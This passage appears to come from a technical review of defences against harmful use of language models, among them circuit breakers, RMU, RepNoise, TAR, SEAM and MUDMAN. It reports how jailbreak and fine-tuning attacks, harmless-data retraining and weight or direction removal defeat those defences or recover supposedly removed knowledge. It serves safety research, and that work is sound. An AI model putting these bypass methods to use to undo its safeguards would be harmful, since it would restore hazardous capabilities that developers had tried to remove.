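The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle is wider. An untreated activation points the same way as the original, so its loss is 1. For the activation (3, 4), the loss is zero at (−4, 3), (4, −3) and any other vector at least 90 degrees from the original. Length doesn't affect the loss, so it is also zero at (−400, 300). Zou and colleagues nevertheless found that the activations often became much longer.

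The cosine is at its maximum at the starting point, so its gradient is zero, and only a small disturbance such as a rounding error can start the activation turning. Once the activation begins to turn, the loss pushes it further.

A second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start, and Zou and colleagues gradually shift weight to the second term until the two count equally. They apply the loss at layers 10 and 20 and train low-rank adapters in every layer up to layer 20. Training takes 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one A100 processor.

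A model that refuses well may never enter the state the trainer wants to disrupt, so the harmful examples must be chosen with care. Zou and colleagues solved this by deleting the harmful requests from the training data and keeping only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the harmless data so that the model would still refuse direct requests. When rerouting works, an attacked model may begin a harmful answer and then lapse into meaningless text.

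They tested the method on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection with its own classifier for judging answers. Across ten settings, nine of them attacks, the average success rate fell from 38% to 4% on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and from 77% to 10% on Mistral 7B. Some attacks went beyond ordinary prompts. One supplied the opening words of the model's answer, another optimised the input vectors directly, and a third altered the activations. Scores for general ability barely changed, but Llama 3 refused 6.2% of 500 harmless requests, up from 2.2%.

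### What happens with a new random target at every step

Zou and colleagues also tried training activations towards random targets with RMU. On Llama 3, the loss failed to converge. On Mistral, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time on average against RMU and 7.0% against rerouting, but RMU lowered the model's conversation score from 7.6 to 7.1 out of 10, while rerouting lowered it only to 7.5.

They then drew a new random target at every training step. This worked on Llama 3 when all the target's coordinates were positive, though less well than rerouting. It failed when the coordinates were centred on zero.

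The angle between successive targets may explain this. Two vectors whose coordinates are random numbers between 0 and 1 typically have a cosine of about 0.75, so new targets keep pointing in much the same direction. Vectors centred on zero typically have a cosine near 0 in a large layer, so each step pushes the activation in an unrelated direction, and the pushes cancel out over many steps. RepNoise avoids this problem because its noise loss compares whole batches instead of assigning each activation its own noise vector.

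RMU's fixed random vector u also has only positive coordinates, which limits the directions it can point in. In a layer with thousands of coordinates, almost every possible u lies about 30 degrees from the vector whose coordinates are all equal.

### Contrastive learning: a margin between groups

Rerouting doesn't specify where harmful activations should end up, so they could in principle land among the harmless ones. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tried to prevent this with a triplet loss, which compares two distances from the same point. If m is the average of the current harmful activations in a batch, and d is a distance, then

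harmful loss = max(0, d(h′, m) − d(h′, h) + harmful margin)

harmless loss = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, m) + harmless margin)

where b and b′ are the original and current activations on harmless text. A harmful activation must be closer to the harmful average than to its own original position, by at least the margin. A harmless one must be closer to its original position than to the harmful average.

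Suppose m is (11, −2), both margins are 6 and d is ordinary straight-line distance. A harmful activation at (3, 4) starts 10 units from m and 0 from its original position, so its loss is 10 − 0 + 6 = 16. After moving 8 units straight towards m, it reaches (9.4, −0.8), where the loss is 2 − 8 + 6 = 0, and it stops moving. A harmless activation at (3, −2) is 8 units from m, which is more than the margin, so it can stay where it is.

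The loss can reach zero only if m is at least 6 units from (3, 4), so the harmful activations have to move away as a group. In their experiments, Simko and colleagues applied the losses to layers 20 to 31 and set the harmful margin to 1,500. Their distance measure combines straight-line distance with cosine distance. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so meeting this margin requires a very large displacement, as with RMU's long targets. Simko and colleagues also penalise changes in the model's predictions on harmless text.

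Simko and colleagues add an optional step to find harmful activations that the defence might miss. They insert a small module at a random layer, train it to make the model give harmful answers, and include the resulting activations in the defence's training data. This raises training time to as much as 12 hours on one H200 processor.

They tested the defences with an attack that optimises input vectors, trying six settings for each of 41 harmful requests and keeping the most harmful result. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded on Llama 3, according to two automatic judges.

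| Defence | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| Representation rerouting | 29% | 90% |
| Contrastive | 12% | 66% |
| Contrastive with attack module | 5% | 76% |

The judges' scores differ because HarmBench's classifier often counts an answer as harmful if it opens by complying, even when the rest is nonsense. StrongREJECT better measures whether an attacker gets anything useful. Using HarmBench's classifier, Zou and colleagues had reported only 9.6% for their own version of this attack against rerouting, so the result depends heavily on the attacker's settings as well as on the judge.

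The contrastive defence failed on five of the 41 requests, and a version that didn't separate harmful activations from harmless ones failed on three. With so few requests, that difference means little, but the test gives no evidence that the separation itself helps. The gains over rerouting may come from grouping the harmful activations together or from the large displacement.

### How the targets compare

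The next table shows the point where each method could leave the activation (3, 4), and that point's loss under all three methods. The settings are the same as in the examples above.

| Position | RMU loss | Rerouting loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (3, 4) | 233 | 1 | 16 |
| RMU target, (16, 12) | 0 | 0.96 | 5.6 |
| Right angle, (−4, 3) | 481 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Near the harmful average, (9.4, −0.8) | 207 | 0.53 | 0 |

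Each method can succeed by its own measure and do badly by the others. An activation that reaches the RMU target is four times as long as it was, but its direction has barely changed. RMU and rerouting would probably agree more closely if activations had thousands of coordinates, because a real activation has many positive and negative coordinates, whose contributions to the dot product with an all-positive target largely cancel. The table omits RepNoise because it doesn't set a target for individual activations.

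The losses also differ in how much information they allow an activation to keep. Rerouting could in principle keep all of it. For example, rotating every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), brings every rerouting loss to zero. The same works for activations with thousands of coordinates if they are rotated in pairs. The later layers would produce nonsense because they were trained on the old directions, but fine-tuning would only have to teach the model one fixed rotation to undo the change.

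The contrastive loss allows harmful activations to differ from one another within their new region, so they too could keep some information about the text. RMU's loss allows no differences at its minimum, but training doesn't reach that minimum in practice, and the small remaining errors can still carry information. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the harmful information is gone, although this doesn't show that the trained models actually keep it in these forms.

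### What the methods were built to resist

Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their models' weights private. If a customer fine-tunes such a model through the company's service, the company can apply RMU again before anyone uses the result, so the researchers left training after unlearning out of their threat model. They tested an attack that the threat model does include, an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer a dangerous question. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since they tried only one biology and one cybersecurity question.

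They also checked what would happen if a developer published the weights. They removed cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral 7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered, so they concluded that the method doesn't protect open models against relearning. They tested the original version of the method, but RMU also works by making activations longer, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

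The fine-tuning data contained the same material that the method had removed, so we can't tell from the recovery whether the model had kept the knowledge or learned it again from the texts. For a developer who publishes weights, the outcome is the same either way if an attacker can obtain similar texts. But the test is weak evidence of what an attacker without such texts could recover.

Zou and colleagues reported no fine-tuning attacks, and the main experiments by Simko and colleagues also left the defended model's weights unchanged. Both teams wanted to stop people from extracting harmful answers from a finished model, so rerouting may still be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, even if fine-tuning defeats it. RepNoise is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, so it fails at its purpose when fine-tuning defeats it.

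Such a company can also use a simpler method, a small classifier that detects harmful activations and stops the model from answering. Zou and colleagues trained one that cut the average attack success rate across five settings on Llama 3 from 33% to 7%, though the attackers didn't know about the classifier. Rerouting cut it to 3%. Anyone who has downloaded a model can switch the classifier off, whereas undoing rerouting requires changing the model itself.

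Fine-tuning is still a fair test of Zou and colleagues' broader claim that circuit breakers remove a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs", rather than particular weaknesses that attackers exploit. If a short run of fine-tuning on a little data brings back detailed harmful answers that the data didn't contain, the ability must have remained in the weights. Resistance to prompts, even to the strong attacks in their tests, can't show whether the ability is gone.

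## Does rehearsing the attack during training make removal last longer?

Rehearsing attacks makes removal last longer, but mainly against attacks like the ones rehearsed, and the best-known version of the method badly damages the model. A developer who uses RepNoise, RMU or rerouting learns only after training whether the removal survives fine-tuning. With rehearsal, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during training and adjusts the original so that the removal better withstands the next attack.

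Tamper attack resistance (TAR) combines rehearsal with a form of noise. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Unless stated otherwise, their figures below come from the 2025 version, in which they corrected several errors.

### Random Mapping

TAR's first stage, Random Mapping, gives each token a fixed random vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Training then turns the activations on harmful text towards these vectors:

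Random Mapping loss = 1 − |cosine of the angle between h′ and the token's random vector| + next-token loss on harmless text

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the random vector is (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.6, so the first part of the loss, which is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine, is 0.4. This part falls to zero when the activation points in the same direction as the vector, as at (5, 0), or in the opposite direction, as at (−5, 0). The loss applies to the running sum after every layer, whereas RepNoise targets the feed-forward updates.

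The target depends only on the current token. If training succeeded completely, the word "cell" would produce the same direction, or its exact opposite, in every harmful text. The model would then have to predict the next token from little more than the current one.

Random Mapping alone lowered the WMDP biosecurity score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, the score averaged 61.6%, so most of the knowledge came back, as it did with RepNoise and RMU.

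### Simulated attacks

The second stage uses meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will behave after further training. Each round has four steps:

1. The trainer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful text for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, the trainer measures how well the safeguard is holding, using harmful text that the simulated attacker didn't train on.
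3. The trainer computes the gradient that would strengthen the safeguard in the attacked copy, and applies it to the original model.
4. A second gradient keeps the original model working on harmless text.

The full objective is:

total loss = resistance weight × average safeguard loss after simulated attacks + retain weight × retain loss

The retain loss combines the next-token loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text.

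Step 3 of TAR approximates the gradient by assuming that the attack shifts the weights by the same amount wherever they start. An exact gradient would require tracking how a change in the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far too much computation. Suppose the attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 1.5, and the safeguard would work better at 1.6. TAR then raises the original weight slightly above 2.0, on the assumption that the attack will still lower it by 0.5.

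Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds, or 48,000 steps of simulated attack, on eight A100 processors. Most of their test attacks took 500 steps. For biosecurity, they rehearsed six attacks, which differed in data and learning rate but all updated every weight in the model.

### Why the safeguard loss is entropy

An earlier meta-learning method, from *Self-Destructing Models*, was designed to maximise the simulated attacker's prediction loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss exploded during the attacker's first few steps but was low again at later ones, so the defence only delayed the attack.

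Averaging unbounded losses can reward a brief spike in the attack's loss over a loss that stays high. Suppose the trainer measures the loss at four points. Losses of 40, 2, 2 and 2 average 11.5, which scores better than a steady loss of 11. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared with a capped loss.

For knowledge removal, TAR maximises entropy instead. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

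entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76. The average across checkpoints can approach this limit only if entropy is high at every checkpoint. High entropy also conflicts with the attacker's aim, since a model can't predict harmful text well while treating all tokens as equally likely.

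When TAR is used to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, its loss rewards the attacked copy of the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

### The authors' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity model, each with three random seeds. They varied the data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and choice of trainable weights. In the table, general knowledge is the MMLU score excluding biosecurity-related subjects.

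| Defence | General knowledge before attacks | Biosecurity before attacks | Biosecurity after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Rehearsal only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TAR (both stages) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Rehearsal accounts for almost all of TAR's resistance. In the corrected results, adding Random Mapping's noise lowered the score after attacks by only 0.3 points, though it lowered the score before any attack from 47.3% to 28.1%. The noise had seemed to make the removal more durable in the 2024 version, where the score after attacks was 46.9% with rehearsal alone and 31.3% with both stages.

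Results also varied widely around the 35.2% average. Most attacks left the model near 25%, but the two that used low-rank adapters brought it to 68% and 62%, and two with a very low learning rate brought it to 60% and 61%. The weakness against low-rank adapters is serious because they are the usual choice for anyone on a small budget. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in 2024 and suggested that future work could easily fix it.

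An earlier version of TAR was vulnerable to attacks that combined harmless and harmful training data. Adding a short attack of this kind to the rehearsals lowered the model's average score after two longer attacks of the same kind from 58.7% to 29.7%. With longer rehearsals, the attacker's loss also took longer to start falling. But a developer can rehearse only the attacks that someone has thought of, and every addition increases the computation needed for training.

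TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model. In the same test, fine-tuning raised the success rate against representation rerouting from 1.4% to 84.8%, so that method's strong resistance to prompts did not protect it against fine-tuning.

### The re-evaluation

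In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and claimed that it withstood thousands of steps. Qi and colleagues then repeated three of those attacks on the released biosecurity model, using the original code and 1,000 steps. They ran each attack five times with the data in a different order. Two of the attacks had originally failed completely, and the third had brought the score to about 45%. In the new runs, each attack brought the score above 60% at least once.

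TAR traced the discrepancy to its data-loading software, which had ignored the chosen seeds and used a default one. As a result, its tests presented the attack data only in orders that the defence had already encountered during rehearsal. After the fix, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in most attacks and then varied from run to run. The 2025 version therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

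Qi and colleagues also put each test question in Llama 3's normal chat format and judged the model's full written answer, instead of comparing its scores for the letters A to D. On this test, the first released TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. Its developers found that the supposedly harmless training data had contained a lot of the material they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data and released a second model, which did not have this weakness.

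Another objection was that the average gave little weight to the attacks that worked best. Of the 28 original attacks, 20 used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used low-rank adapters.

### Resistance through instability

Much of TAR's apparent durability seems to come from very large gradients at the start of an attack. Qi and colleagues suspected that these gradients wrecked the model before it could learn anything. When they made the fine-tuning more stable, the biosecurity score largely recovered.

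The original results fit this diagnosis. The model trained with rehearsal alone scored 47.3% on biosecurity before the attacks and 35.5% after them. Fine-tuning on biology should not make a model worse at biology unless it also damages the model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR kept the biosecurity score low after an attack, general knowledge was low too. In one 1,000-step attack, the loss never fell below 7, and a loss of 7 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about one in 1,100. Attacks with very low learning rates succeeded, which also fits, because smaller steps do less damage when gradients are large.

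TAR's objective doesn't distinguish between a model that has lost its hazardous knowledge and one that collapses when someone trains it, because both would produce high entropy after a simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a collapse is acceptable because the attacker is responsible for preserving the model's abilities. This is reasonable if the attacker can't avoid the collapse, but Qi and colleagues avoided it. They even recovered much of the biosecurity score by training on the retain set.

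### Damage to ordinary use

TAR also damages the model before anyone attacks it. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their biology, chemistry and cybersecurity models lost an average of 10.6 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That figure understates the damage, because MMLU is multiple-choice and doesn't require the model to write anything. Qi and colleagues included tests that require writing.

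| Test | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The models often produced nonsense when they had to write out an answer. They also complied with more harmful requests (last row), so removing hazardous biology had weakened their refusals.

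Cleaning the training data closed one gap in the defence, but it made the second model worse than the first at discussing ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and often got garbled answers. To measure this, they used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

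TAR models can still learn some harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on economics texts, the biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned model may perform poorly if users' data contains anything resembling the forget set.

The developer can reduce the damage to general knowledge by giving resistance less weight, but the removal then holds up less well against attacks. Lowering the resistance weight from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge by 7.8 points, from 54.7% to 62.5%, and raised the average biosecurity score after attacks by 4.7 points, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

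### Models designed to self-destruct

Some defences deliberately make a model collapse under harmful fine-tuning while trying to leave it intact for everyone else. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their version SEAM. It ties harmful learning to a loss of general ability by making the gradients on harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. For a small step of harmful fine-tuning,

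change in harmless loss ≈ −learning rate × (harmful gradient · harmless gradient)

If the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless text are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), their dot product is −25. So with a learning rate of 0.01, a step that improves the model on harmful text raises its loss on harmless text by 0.25. If the gradients were at right angles, the step would hardly change the loss on harmless text.

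SEAM trains on the cosine between the two gradients, along with a refusal loss and a layer-by-layer ascent loss taken from RepNoise. The ascent loss makes the attack take more steps, so the damage has more time to build up. TAR simulates a whole attack, while SEAM targets only the gradients at the current weights. It estimates how to change them by recomputing them at slightly shifted weights.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues defended a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with seven categories of harm from BeaverTails and attacked it with the other seven. General ability is the average score on four standard tests.

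| Attack learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, undefended | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 0.12 | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| Middle | 0.79 | 0.00 | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| Highest | 0.78 | 0.00 | 48.9% | 26.6% |

Before any attack, SEAM lowered general ability by less than one point, and the defended model learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original. This is a much better tradeoff than TAR's. However, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded by the paper's own standard, which counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 0.10 and its general ability stays above 30%.

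The main doubt is whether an attacker can learn the harmful task without triggering the collapse, since gradients that are opposed at the released weights may not stay opposed as the weights change. Wang and colleagues tested several ways around the defence, including mixing harmless data into the attack. When 20% of the data was harmful, harmfulness reached 0.095 and general ability stayed at 50.8%, so the model neither became very harmful nor collapsed. They left to future work attacks designed specifically to preserve general ability. TAR also looked strong until others adapted their attacks to it.

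### Rehearsal with less damage

MUDMAN also rehearses the attack but tries to avoid the damage to ordinary abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning only makes the parts of the network that hold harmful knowledge dormant. Gradients can't reach inactive parts, so training can't erase them further. On this hypothesis, a simulated attack helps because it reactivates those parts and exposes them to further training.

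TAR lets the resistance gradient disturb the model, then relies on the retain loss to repair the damage. MUDMAN instead blocks updates that would damage the model. For each weight, it compares the removal gradient with the gradient on harmless text, averaged over recent batches, and keeps the update only if the signs match. If the removal gradient is (2, −1, 3) and the harmless-text gradient is (1, 4, 2), the update uses (2, 0, 3), leaving the second weight unchanged because its gradients have opposite signs. MUDMAN also rescales the removal gradient to a constant length because it otherwise shrinks late in training.

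Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. Most of the advantage came from blocking the conflicting updates. Rehearsal clearly helped in the biosecurity tests, where they rejected any run that lowered the MMLU score by more than one point. In some other tests, leaving out rehearsal made no significant difference.

The comparison only covered models of up to about a billion parameters, and its version of TAR lacked Random Mapping, although that stage contributed almost nothing to durability in TAR's corrected results. More importantly, the settings were selected by how well they withstood one fixed fine-tuning attack, and the reported scores came from the same search. MUDMAN therefore hasn't been tested against the changes in data order and training settings that revealed TAR's weakness.

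Research on rehearsal continued in 2026. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* works on larger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* examines why defences erode under continued training. Hossain and colleagues describe a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. For example, TAR, SEAM and MUDMAN were tested on different models against different attacks, so their results can't show which method lasts longest.

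## Is the harmful information gone, or only hidden?

Most of the evidence suggests that these defences hide harmful information rather than remove it. RepNoise alters a model at every layer, but in the version that best resists attack, a simple classifier can still tell harmful text from harmless text almost as well as before. Qi and colleagues restored much of that model's harmful behaviour by training it on 100 harmless examples, which could not have taught it the harmful answers. Audits of other methods for removing knowledge from a trained model (unlearning) have mostly found the same pattern.

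### What would count as removal

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the strictest definition of removal. A fact is gone only if the model's final weights do not depend on it, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the final weights and the fact must be zero. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model on texts with that date and then removed the fact, it should be impossible to tell from the final weights which date was true.

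No one can directly check whether the information is gone from a large model, because that would require training many copies on different versions of the facts. Researchers instead try to read the information from the model's activations, or train the model on the removed material and see whether it learns faster than a model that never knew it. Qi and colleagues propose training on unrelated data, arguing that this should not restore a capability the model has truly lost.

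The relearning-speed test needs a model that never knew the material, which usually doesn't exist for large language models. Deeb and Roger add that the test misjudges defences designed to slow fine-tuning. For example, a RepNoise model's slow relearning largely disappeared after the method's creators sharpened the loss landscape.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. RMU pushes harmful activations towards a fixed vector, after which almost none of the harmful information can be read from the activations. But *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning an RMU model on ten examples from the retain set restored most of its hazardous biology knowledge.

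The opposite happened in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which used representation rerouting to stop GPT-2 from writing toxic text. The model's average toxicity fell from 0.281 to 0.120, and training on 1,000 harmless examples left it at 0.124. Training on ten toxic examples then raised it to 0.438, well above the original 0.281. After the same attack, four models with other defences reached only 0.169 to 0.253. The rebound doesn't prove that the information was hidden, because the toxic examples could have taught the model something new, but a developer who tested only with harmless data would not have seen the rebound.

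A model can also give the right answer without having been trained on it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier from scratch without some typical photographs of aeroplanes. It still labelled nearly all of them correctly, because they looked like the other aeroplanes in its training data. Being able to read information from a model after removal therefore does not always mean that the removal failed.

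Unlearning can also make a text far less likely than it would be under a model that never saw it, and that unusually low probability can identify the text. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out that someone could recover the right answer to a multiple-choice question by picking the option to which the model gives the lowest probability. RepNoise's ascent loss carries this risk because it has no upper limit. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, the predictions of models unlearned with gradient ascent and a related method were 0.7 to 1.2 away from the retrained model's. Methods that try to restore the predictions of a model without the data came within about 0.1.

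### Changes inside the RepNoise model

Rosati and colleagues think RepNoise resists further fine-tuning because it removes harmful information at every layer, whereas adversarial loss, the version without noise, mainly changes the last few. RepNoise also changed the weights more evenly across layers than adversarial loss did, which is consistent with this explanation.

To test the idea, they froze some of Llama 2's 32 layers during the defence, so that only the others could change, and then attacked the resulting models. The table gives the harmfulness scores.

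| Layers frozen during the defence | Low rate, 1,000 examples | Low rate, 10,000 examples | Middle rate, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Language-model head only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

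Freezing layers 20 to 31 had little effect on the defence, but freezing the earliest layers made it fail. Under the weakest attack, the model with its earliest layers frozen did worse than an undefended model.

The row for freezing only the last layer doesn't fit the pattern. Freezing that layer alone raised the score to 0.67 under one attack, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, left it at 0.13. Each row comes from a single defended model, and changing the random seed can be enough to make RepNoise fail, so this difference may be chance. The failure with early layers frozen is less likely to be chance, because all three seeds that Rosati and colleagues tried withstood the attack in the last column, and this model did not.

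The experiment shows where RepNoise has to change the weights, but not that it erases information there. Every later layer depends on the output of the early layers, so a change near the start can disrupt the whole computation while leaving whatever information the later weights hold intact.

Rosati and colleagues also applied the language-model head to the activations at each layer, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. Adversarial loss lowered the probability of the harmful texts mostly near the last layer, while RepNoise lowered it fairly evenly across all layers. The ascent loss trains for this, so the result confirms that the training reached its target, but the activations could still contain harmful information that the head doesn't decode. After a successful attack at a higher learning rate, the probabilities of harmful text returned to roughly those of an attacked model that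 never had the defence.

Rosati and colleagues also plotted the last layer's activations along the two directions of greatest variation. After RepNoise, the activations for harmful texts were much less spread out, which the researchers interpret as a loss of structure. But harmful and harmless texts still separated along one of the two directions, and the plot leaves out more than 4,000 other directions.

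### What probes can and cannot show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Rosati and colleagues ran 15,000 BeaverTails question-and-answer pairs, half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged the activations at each layer. They trained a probe on 80% of the pairs to tell safe from unsafe, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

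The probe results in the body of the paper come from an early version of RepNoise, with the weight β set to 4. Probes were clearly less accurate on this version than on the original model or one trained with adversarial loss (p < 5 × 10⁻¹²). But a model with β = 4 resisted attack poorly, reaching a harmfulness score of 0.65 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the main version, which uses β = 0.001. On the main version, average probe accuracy was just 0.003 lower than on the original model, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

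The more resistant version of RepNoise lost less of this information, though it should have lost more if RepNoise resisted attacks by removing it. Two settings can't establish a general rule, but they don't support the claim that removal explains the resistance.

Fine-tuning the undefended model on harmful data made its answers far more harmful but didn't improve the probe's accuracy either. Attacking the main RepNoise model lowered the accuracy by another 0.006. Rosati and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning uses information the model already has. If so, this kind of probe is a poor measure of how harmful a model has become or could become.

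The probe also measures the wrong thing for this purpose. A defender wants to remove the content of harmful answers, but the probe tests whether the activations reveal that a text is harmful, which is at most one bit of information. A model needs that bit to refuse, so a defence that preserves refusals should leave it readable.

Even a well-chosen probe can mislead. It may succeed by detecting something incidental, such as the typical length of unsafe answers, and the model may not use what the probe found. It may also fail where a more flexible one might succeed. Suppose a layer with two coordinates gives harmful texts the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless texts (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe can classify at most three of these four activations correctly. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one, and a later layer could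 learn to compute it.

Probes also can't detect knowledge in weights that the current activations don't use. RMU changes only three early layers of Zephyr-7B, so any knowledge stored in later layers is still there, but those layers no longer receive the input that would draw it out. Deeb and Roger make the same point, noting that probes find little knowledge in RMU models although some prompts still extract it.

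### Recovery after harmless training

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the published RepNoise model separately on two sets of 100 examples. One set contained harmless questions answered in the voice of an obedient assistant. The other contained ordinary instructions and answers that other researchers had selected from a larger dataset because such examples tend to weaken a model's safety training. They ran each attack five times and tested the model on three collections of harmful questions. The model largely returned to answering harmful questions, so they doubted that RepNoise had removed the harmful information.

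The RepNoise paper contains similar tests, with a more favourable verdict. A GPT-4 judge rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Harmless training data | Original Llama 2, before and after | RepNoise, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples of an obedient assistant | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
| 52,002 ordinary instructions | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

The scores don't support Rosati and colleagues' claim that RepNoise "defends against both benign and identity shifting attacks". In the first test, RepNoise prevented only about a quarter of the increase, and the model still became very harmful. In the second, the rating rose more with RepNoise (0.97) than without it (0.66). Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that the model was slightly more susceptible in this case, but stress that its rating stayed fairly low. For the obedient-assistant test, they used β = 4, the setting at which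 probes had found the clearest loss of information.

Fine-tuning on some harmless data has little effect on the model's harmfulness. Rosati and colleagues trained the main RepNoise model on five tasks that involved turning text into structured data. Its harmfulness score was 0.02 or lower for four of them. For the fifth, which used restaurant descriptions, the score rose from 0.05 before the training to 0.16 after it.

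Qi and colleagues ran a comparable test on TAR, the defence that trains a model against simulated attacks. They trained TAR's second biosecurity model on the retain set, which should contain only material the model was meant to keep. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions largely recovered, both with TAR's own training code and with the standard Hugging Face trainer. This evidence would be weaker if some hazardous biology remained in that retain set, as it did in the version used for the first TAR model.

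### Audits of other unlearning methods

The audit by Łucki and colleagues is especially informative because it compares unlearning with ordinary refusal training. They started from Zephyr-7B and tested RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) for refusal training, teaching the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

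| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After training on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing one direction per layer | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After removing 1% to 2.4% of weights | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

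The scoring always counted the most probable of the four options as the model's answer, so refusing to answer could not lower the score. Refusal training still produced the lowest score in the first row, although no one thinks it deletes knowledge. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, even when the scoring ignores refusals.

One way to read answers from a model's activations is to apply the language-model head partway through the network. RMU resisted this technique best, but it was also the easiest method to undo. Training on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the harmful knowledge in all three models.

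The last two rows involve no further training. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing each treated model with the original, so the test used some information from the original. But they removed the same directions for all 1,273 questions, and these directions could hardly have supplied the answer to each one. Setting weights to zero adds no facts either, so the knowledge must already have been in the treated model.

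NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it unlearns more deeply. But it lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

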